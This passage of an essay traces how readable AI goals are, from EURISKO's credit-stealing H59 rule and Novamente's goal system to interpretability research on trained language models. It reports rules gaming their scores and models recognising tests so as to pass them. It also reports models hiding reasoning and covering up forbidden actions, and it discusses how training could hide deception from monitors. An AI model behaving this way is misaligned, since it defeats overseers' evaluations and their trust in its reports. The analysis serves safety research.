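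According to Lenat, the rule that put its name on other rules' discoveries was called H59, and it reached a Worth of 999. If ten other rules each made one valuable conjecture, each would have its name on one, while H59 would have its name on all ten. In Johnson's slightly different account, the rule searched for new concepts that already had high scores, put its name on them, and did nothing useful.

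Anyone who judged EURISKO's rules by their scores would have concluded that H59 was almost the best one. The score was supposed to measure usefulness, but in practice a rule could also score well by having its name in the right place. H59 was a short piece of code that EURISKO had produced by varying its existing rules, and its high score can be explained without supposing that it was trying to deceive people. The fault is therefore simpler than the deliberate concealment Yudkowsky worried about, and could occur in a much less intelligent system.

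Novamente might have had a similar problem. Its economy was supposed to reward Atoms and processes that contributed to goals, which required an accurate record of what contributed. An Atom that was often active when the system succeeded might collect rewards without having helped. The team's prototype of the economy was too incomplete to show how well the full version would have handled such cases.

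CFAI offers a better defence, which is to measure an action's value by comparing what happens with it and without it. If someone had switched H59 off, the other rules would have made the same conjectures, so by this standard H59 had contributed nothing. The defence works only if the AI applies the same comparison to its own parts. That could take a lot of computation in a system with thousands of rules, since testing each one might mean running the system again without it.

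The case also supports explicit design, because the visible score led people to the fault. But Lenat read EURISKO's output closely. While it was designing fleets for the war game Traveller, he went through its results after every 12 hours or so of computing. He removed rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he "understood and liked", so the rules had to suit a human reader as well as win battles. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for EURISKO's victory in the 1981 national tournament.

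That kind of supervision depends on how much there is to read and how fast the program works. Lenat caught H59 only after its score had nearly reached the maximum. A rule that added its name to one discovery in twenty might have settled at an unremarkable score of 600, and Lenat would have had no special reason to examine it.

The Traveller tournament shows that knowing a program's goal exactly may not tell anyone what it will do. Everybody knew that EURISKO's fleet was supposed to win under the published rules. One rule was that a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was happy with such loopholes because he wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about real naval warfare. H59 had also exploited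 a loophole, but in the scoring system Lenat relied on.

### What changes as the AI learns

Programmers' understanding of a goal can go out of date even if the AI never rewrites its code. The sentence "readers get the books they asked for" can stay the same while the AI's concept of "get" changes with each month's records. If the AI does rewrite its code, that raises the further problems of goal drift.

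The format can also change. EURISKO stored the components of each electronic device in a slot called "Parts", but as its designs became more complicated, the slot got too full, and the program replaced it with more specific slots, such as one for gates. EURISKO created about one new kind of slot for every seven new rules, according to Lenat, so someone reading its entries would have had to keep learning what new slots meant.

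EURISKO's basic control procedures changed much less, mainly because the program introduced bugs whenever it tried to edit them. Lenat had stored them in an editable form in the hope that the program would improve them. A more capable program might have succeeded, and its engineers would then have had to study the new procedures too.

The best defence of this premise is that programmers can keep reading the system as it changes, as Lenat did. A Friendly AI that followed Yudkowsky's rule against concealment would also point out changes its programmers had missed. But LOGI was meant to replace programmer-supplied concepts with its own as early as possible, so the parts of the goal that its programmers understood best would be the first to change. The designs undermine this premise more than they do the other four.

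### What programmers would gain

An explicit goal system does not guarantee that programmers can tell what an AI wants, but it would make the AI's motives easier to investigate, partly because engineers would know where to look first. An engineer who suspects that Novamente has a bad goal can start with the Supergoal Pool instead of searching millions of Atoms, just as Lenat's team could start with the rule that had a Worth of 999.

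A known format also helps readers. Early versions of EURISKO's rules had two large blocks of code, one for the conditions and one for the actions, some of them over a page long. Lenat gradually divided these blocks into many small slots, each with a specific purpose, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. A reader knew what sort of code a slot for defining new concepts would contain, and roughly how long it should take to run, before looking at it. For example, one kind of test was supposed to be much faster than another, so EURISKO could detect and correct a new rule in which it was slower. Lenat divided the rules mainly so that EURISKO could modify them successfully, but the change must also have made them easier for people to read.

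Reading a program's code can also reveal failures that tests would almost never find. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's article, a reader gave the example of quicksort, a common sorting method. Tests on a thousand large random lists would suggest that it is always fast, but someone who reads the code can construct a rare list of a million items that takes roughly a trillion steps to sort instead of 20 million. Similarly, an engineer might read the code that passes value from goals to subgoals and notice that Novamente could assign value to watering a plant with seawater, even if this had never happened in a test.

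Perhaps the most useful advantage of an explicit goal system is that it records how its goals, beliefs and plans are connected. With EURISKO, for example, Lenat could explain why the energy gun's usefulness score had fallen from 500 to 100. In many simulated battles, ships with enough armour had proved invulnerable to the gun, so almost all ships carried that armour. He could also see that EURISKO had drawn a sensible rule from this for the wrong reason. The rule advised against having many weapons that can't hit anything at one of the possible ranges. The energy gun did have that limitation, but its main problem was armour.

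Such connections would help the librarians too. If they noticed a book on the shelf that the system listed as scanned out, they could trace the AI's plan back to its goal and find the belief that scanning a book out means a reader gets it. They would then know to correct the concept of "get" and leave the goal as it was. If they had seen only the AI's behaviour, they might have concluded that it wanted to keep books away from readers.

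## From designed systems to trained ones

Novamente's ideas survived in a line of successors still in development. LOGI had no successor, and in late 2002 Yudkowsky decided that he didn't yet know how to build an AI and postponed the attempt. The most capable AI systems of 2026 came from neither project. Engineers train them on data and don't write a component to hold their goals.

### From Novamente to Hyperon

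OpenCog began in 2008 with code that the Novamente company released publicly. In the two volumes of *Engineering General Intelligence* (2014), Goertzel and two colleagues described CogPrime, a design for a complete mind built on that code. CogPrime kept the network of Atoms, the probabilistic logic, the evolved programs and the economy of attention. It also kept a separate system for motivation, which now drew on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory that behaviour serves a small set of basic needs.

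By 2021, part of the OpenCog community was developing a new version, OpenCog Hyperon, while the older code, "OpenCog Classic", was still used for practical jobs, according to *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021). Hyperon still stores its knowledge in a network of nodes and links called the Atomspace. The team considered using an existing database instead, but Alexey Potapov, one of the developers, recalls in *OpenCog Hyperon* that AGI's requirements were too distinctive for that.

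The main novelty is a programming language called MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. A MeTTa program is a piece of the Atomspace that describes how to replace or add to other pieces. In an invented example, one program finds every record of an egg under a couch and adds a plan to look there. Because that program is also made of Atoms, a second program can find and rewrite it.

Novamente's engineers wrote its MindAgents as ordinary software that worked on the Atoms from outside. In Hyperon the reasoning methods are themselves networks of Atoms, as *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) explains, and they are stored with the system's knowledge. The system could therefore revise them with the same operations it uses to update a fact. That suits an AI meant to improve itself, but it also means that an engineer who has read everything the team wrote may not have read the methods the system is running.

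Hyperon can also include trained networks. Goertzel plans to connect language models through a "Neural Space", which MeTTa programs could query like the rest of the system's knowledge. The logical part could also guide the retraining of a language model. If the plan works, a goal written in Atoms might depend on answers from a network that nobody can fully read. Hyperon would then have both the old problem of unnamed Atoms and the newer one of uninterpreted numbers.

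The 2021 and 2023 papers mostly describe this infrastructure and the plans for it. The 2021 paper formally describes MeTTa and largely leaves aside the argument that it would make a good language of thought for an AGI. As of late 2026 nobody has used Hyperon to build a general intelligence, so engineers still have no full-scale system in which to test whether they could read goals like Novamente's.

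### Yudkowsky's later judgement

Yudkowsky has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, which includes CFAI (June 2001), as the work of a different person with the same name. He described work from 2002 and 2003, which includes LOGI (April 2002), as "an iffy call".

Yudkowsky later wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that the LOGI paper had really been about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence, though "at the time, I thought I was writing about AI". After he put the draft online, a reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that his view of AI looked much like his view of the human mind, and asked whether he was staying too close to the human design. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" was probably too difficult for human engineers because they wouldn't be able to understand it while building it.

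By 2008 he regarded that reply as an excuse. He argued that anyone who understands flight can build a flying machine in almost any shape, and that believing it needs feathers shows a lack of that understanding. Another problem, which he had no reason to notice at the time, is that the reply assumes engineers have to understand a mind to build it. Training has since let them build very capable systems that they don't understand.

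Yudkowsky changed his view because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a device that was neither a mind nor a product of evolution but still forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He generalised from the device, evolution and human intelligence to the idea of an *optimization process*, meaning anything that steers the future into a small region of what is possible. He now pictured an AI as a model that links possible actions to outcomes, together with a utility function that scores those outcomes. With a different function, the same machinery would steer toward different outcomes. He concluded that a goal system he had designed in 1997, before CFAI, would have wiped out humanity and filled its surroundings with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

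Yudkowsky later criticized his 2001 self for not taking the danger seriously enough. In 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI as a precaution for people who couldn't be sure how a design would turn out, and he didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence could really devote itself to something as pointless as paperclips. By 2008 he thought it plainly could. His criticism doesn't settle whether CFAI's supergoal would have been readable if someone had built it.

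In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that in late 2002 he decided he had to stop and say "I'm not ready to write code". He thought a researcher lost a great deal of status by saying this, since people in AGI respected those who had code or were at least about to write some. In the comments, the AI researcher Shane Legg doubted the plan to solve Friendliness before building AGI. He thought that anyone who tried this without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also thought that the solution would take longer than the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would be overtaken.

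Yudkowsky answered that the two problems were one: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He meant that safety rules out many possible designs, so nobody can build a general intelligence first and add good goals afterwards. His remark also implies that inspecting an AI's goal module would not be enough to understand the AI, because the other modules would determine what those goals led to. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later. He has turned out to be right about the order of events, since powerful systems have arrived while the methods for aligning them are still imperfect.

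### The hope for readable AI after 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed both neural networks and symbolic AI, which is built from logical statements. He remarked that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, and he did not expect symbolic programs to produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon.

Yudkowsky did think some methods were easier to inspect than others. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagine a bank that uses machine learning to judge mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank answers that its program isn't given applicants' race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. They write that it may be nearly impossible to find out why if the program is a complicated neural network or the product of simulated evolution. If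 it uses decision trees (branching lists of questions) or Bayesian networks, an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods.

The example is convincing for mortgages because people have already named the inputs, which is also why Novamente's rule about five genes was readable. The example is weaker evidence about a mind that invents its own concepts, and in 2013 Muehlhauser was already questioning whether the advantage would hold in very large systems. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also saw that a general AI would pose a harder problem than the bank's program. Nobody could check its behaviour in every situation beforehand, so people would have to verify what it was trying to do.

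Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein took up that problem for Yudkowsky's institute in a research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They did not think that extensive testing plus a feeling that the system would keep working was good enough, and they wanted a formal understanding of why it should behave well. One of their examples shows how fragile a readable goal can be:

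1. Programmers want an AI to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.
2. They look at the AI's model of the world, find the part that represents atoms, and write a tool that counts the right ones.
3. The AI learns nuclear physics and replaces its model with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons.
4. The tool no longer finds any carbon. Every future now appears to contain no diamond, and the AI has no reason to prefer one to another.

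Soares and Fallenstein assumed the second step for the sake of the example. They left open which kinds of world-model would let programmers find the terms of a goal in a realistic system. Over thirteen years, the institute's work had gone from drawing goals as boxes in a diagram to asking whether anyone could locate goals inside a system.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares complain that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers know the procedure that produces the numbers in a model, but they can't explain how those numbers produce its behaviour. The book compares this to having a person's DNA, which biologists can read letter by letter but can't use to predict what the person will think. A similar phrase is now common outside their circle. For example, *The Story So Far*, a popular account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes language models as "grown,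 not built".

Only some of the connections between LOGI and this complaint are documented. Hyperon's developers trace the Atomspace to Novamente in their own papers. One reader on the LessWrong forum wrote that CFAI had inspired them to get involved in Friendly AI, and a comment in the same discussion described it as largely superseded by *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The 2014 agenda cites and builds on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on self-modifying AI.

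The evidence is weaker for the preference for readable methods. Bostrom and Yudkowsky supported their claim about decision trees with a statistics textbook, not with LOGI or CFAI. Yudkowsky worked on all of these texts, so some continuity is likely, but he says he had broken with his early thinking in between. Researchers who now study the insides of trained networks gave a different motive. Elhage and colleagues wrote in a 2021 paper that language models kept surprising both their creators and their users, and they compared their work to recovering source code from a compiled program. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes that paper at length. Their tools resemble Yudkowsky's flight recorder in some ways, but this statement doesn't show that he influenced them.

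### A network with no place for goals

Training a network consists of a very large number of small corrections. The engineers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model this is at first how poorly it predicts the next piece of text. An automatic procedure then calculates how the loss would change if each number in the network, called a weight, were slightly larger, and adjusts it:

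new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 0.48. The procedure does this for billions of weights at a time and repeats it on more data. Later in training, developers also reward answers that people or other programs rate highly.

Engineers write the loss and the reward themselves, so training has an explicit goal, but the finished model doesn't contain it. The model is a set of weights that happened to score well. EURISKO kept its Worth scores inside the program, where Lenat could see that H59 had an unusually high one. A developer who opens a trained model finds no such scores for its parts and no list of what it values.

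Developers can write instructions in English at the start of a conversation. These are readable, but whether the model follows them, and how it interprets them, depends on the weights. McDermott's warning about a data structure named "GOAL" also applies to a paragraph that begins "Your goal is".

A given network may not even have a goal to find. In the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko gave the example of a program that outputs A, then B, then A again, forever. Roko said the program wasn't maximising anything, because it keeps leaving whichever state it might prefer. Another commenter proposed a utility function that gives the top score to alternating and zero to everything else. Roko replied that if utility functions can score whole histories, every possible agent maximises one, so the description becomes trivial.

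Roko's point applies to trained models. An observer can always invent a goal that matches what a model has done so far, but the goal is useful only if it also predicts what the model will do in new situations. Knowing whether anything inside the model represents the goal helps with that prediction.

Training can produce internal structures that nobody designed. Anthropic reports finding one in its model Claude and describes it as a mental workspace for thoughts that don't appear in the output. So a trained network could in principle develop a part that works like a supergoal. An engineer could find Novamente's Supergoal Pool by reading the documentation, but researchers would have to discover the trained network's equivalent, establish what it does and check that there isn't a second one.

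### Reading a network after training

Interpretability is the attempt to find out what trained networks are doing inside. Researchers have the great advantage of being able to see every simulated neuron, connection and activation (the number a neuron produces when the network runs). For years the most ambitious hoped to work backwards from these to a complete explanation.

An early obstacle was that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks meant to separate the neurons' activity into a long list of simpler features.

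Two of the leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems it could help solve directly. The team's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* says that it no longer concentrates on sparse autoencoders, and lists auditing and monitoring models among its current aims. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months.

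Part of the reason is urgency, because developers have relied on reading what models write while they reason, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, which is close to the question Yudkowsky designed the flight recorder to answer.

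The approach that Lindsey calls tractable is to translate a network's activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reproduce the list from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reproduced list match the original.

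In a toy version with three numbers instead of thousands, the activations might be (3, −1, 2) and the description might be "suspects that this is a test". If the second copy turns those words back into (2.8, −0.9, 1.7), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14. A vaguer description, such as "is reading a question", would give the second copy less information and probably produce a larger error.

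When the team used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They confirmed their case studies with independent methods. They also gave the tool to automated investigators trying to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misbehave.

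However, the training only requires that the second copy can rebuild the activations from the descriptions, not that the descriptions are true or even readable. The two copies could in theory end up using a private code, or add plausible details that don't lower the score. The readable log that Yudkowsky proposed had a similar weakness, and here both the writer and the reader of the description start out as copies of the model being studied, so the independent checks are important. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such translation tools, but according to Lindsey they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

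Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who first described the confusing neurons, now thinks they misread the evidence and that full explanation is not so hard. For *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata retrained the old picture classifier on the same data with modern improvements to its layout. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. In Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

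In this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began by detecting one thing and then extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". In reply, testingthewaters regretted that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs, but thought at least some of the work would transfer.

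If Cammarata is right, trained networks are easier to interpret than Novamente's Atoms, most of which had no names. But knowing what each neuron represents would still not be enough to identify a motive, just as knowing what every word in a novel means doesn't explain why a character acts. The labels may also be wrong, as an engineer's label for an Atom could be. Researchers derive a neuron's label from the texts on which it responded, and that label may not hold for texts they never tried.

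### The case that something was lost

People disagree about what was lost in the change from designed systems to trained ones. On one view, the change removed a safeguard, because an explicit goal system would at least have made an AI's motives easier to investigate.

Nanda and colleagues recount the best recent evidence for this view. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. For a while, the tests measured whether the model recognised that it was being tested. With a designed AI, researchers could have read the goal system directly.

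Hand-designed architectures would have let programmers put a particular goal in place as well as see it. In Yudkowsky's design, programmers would write a first description of Friendliness and correct it later. Developers now have to instil a model's values indirectly, through examples, rewards and documents about how it should behave. Lindsey reports that such training often generalises poorly and may change a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

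The weakness of this view is that it compares existing trained systems with hypothetical designed ones. Nobody knows what LOGI or Novamente would have looked like at the size of a modern model, or whether either could have become capable enough to need a safeguard. A designed AI intelligent enough to recognise tests might also have learned concepts its programmers couldn't interpret. To test whether the safeguard works, someone would have to design a system of comparable ability by hand and see whether its engineers could detect a bad goal that its behaviour concealed.

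### The case that there was little to lose

An opposing view holds that the old safeguard existed mostly in theory, and the strongest evidence for this comes from the designers themselves. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both expected people to have trouble reading the concepts an AI had formed. By 2014 the institute's own researchers had used the diamond example to show that even a correctly located goal could lose its meaning when the AI learned physics.

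On this view, any system that forms its own concepts will be hard to read, whether it was designed or trained, and a general intelligence has to form its own concepts. LOGI and Novamente would have had this problem as soon as they started working, but trained models worked first, so the problem appeared in them first.

This argument is strong on readability, but it does not show that nothing was lost. EURISKO learned a great deal for itself, yet Lenat could still explain how it had reached particular conclusions, which most developers cannot do for a particular answer from a language model. The comparison is unfair because language models are far larger and more capable than EURISKO was, and nobody knows how much of the difference in explainability is due to size. Still, it suggests that a learning system with a deliberately organised structure can stay partly readable for a while.

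The view also doesn't account for the ability to choose a goal in the first place. Even if programmers could never have read Friendliness in a mature AI, they might still have preferred to start with a goal they had written over one that emerged from billions of corrections. The size of that advantage depends on whether the AI would have kept the goal as it learned, which nobody tested.

### The case that trained networks are open

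Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected the gloomy premise that both of these views share. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they objected to calling neural networks black boxes, because in computing the term means a system whose insides you can't access, and developers can easily read and change every number in a network. Parents and teachers have to shape a child's values without access to the child's brain, but training a network is more like adjusting the brain directly, millions of times, in whatever direction improves its behaviour.

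Belrose and Pope argued that people can control a network without understanding it, because the training procedure automatically identifies which weights contributed to a bad result and changes them. They argued that if a network devoted some of its capacity to a secret plot, training would tend to dismantle that part and reuse it for something that improved performance.

Their argument is stronger than the description of unnamed Atoms may make it seem. Language models provide much of what Yudkowsky wanted from his resource-intensive flight recorder, with little extra effort. The weights don't change during ordinary use, so a developer who has saved them and the text of a conversation can recompute the network's activity at any word, apart from small rounding differences. Researchers can return years later with better tools. They can also rerun the same moment a thousand times with one thing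 changed, which psychologists can't do with a person.

Anthropic's researchers used this kind of access on Sonnet 4.5. They identified a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. With that recognition partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases, compared with none in the ordinary test. Nobody had designed a part of the model for noticing tests, but the researchers found one and weakened it without a full explanation of the network.

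Critics of Belrose and Pope have mostly accepted that the access exists but questioned what it achieves. Someone can read every number in a network without understanding what the numbers do, a distinction Yudkowsky and Soares draw with DNA. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who replied within days, objected that Belrose and Pope's optimism was largely about systems like today's language models and might not carry over to future AIs trained in other ways. Training also corrects only what affects the loss or the reward. It can do very little about a plot that never affects a score during training, and a network that accepts smiley faces will keep accepting them if none appear among the examples.

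The evidence since 2023 supports part of their case. Researchers have found and altered specific things inside models, and translation into text has revealed beliefs the models didn't state. If Cammarata's figures hold up, individual neurons are far more legible than almost anyone thought when Belrose and Pope wrote. But the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, so 8% may not be the true rate. It is also easier to find a pattern someone was looking for than an aim nobody has thought of.

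Because a network is easy to change, training can also make it harder to read. Suppose a monitor flags a model whenever its activity suggests an intention to deceive, and the developers train the model until the flags stop. The training may have removed the intention or changed it into a form the monitor can't detect, and the monitor's reading will be the same in both cases. Developers can guard against this by keeping some of their tools out of training and using them only to check the result.
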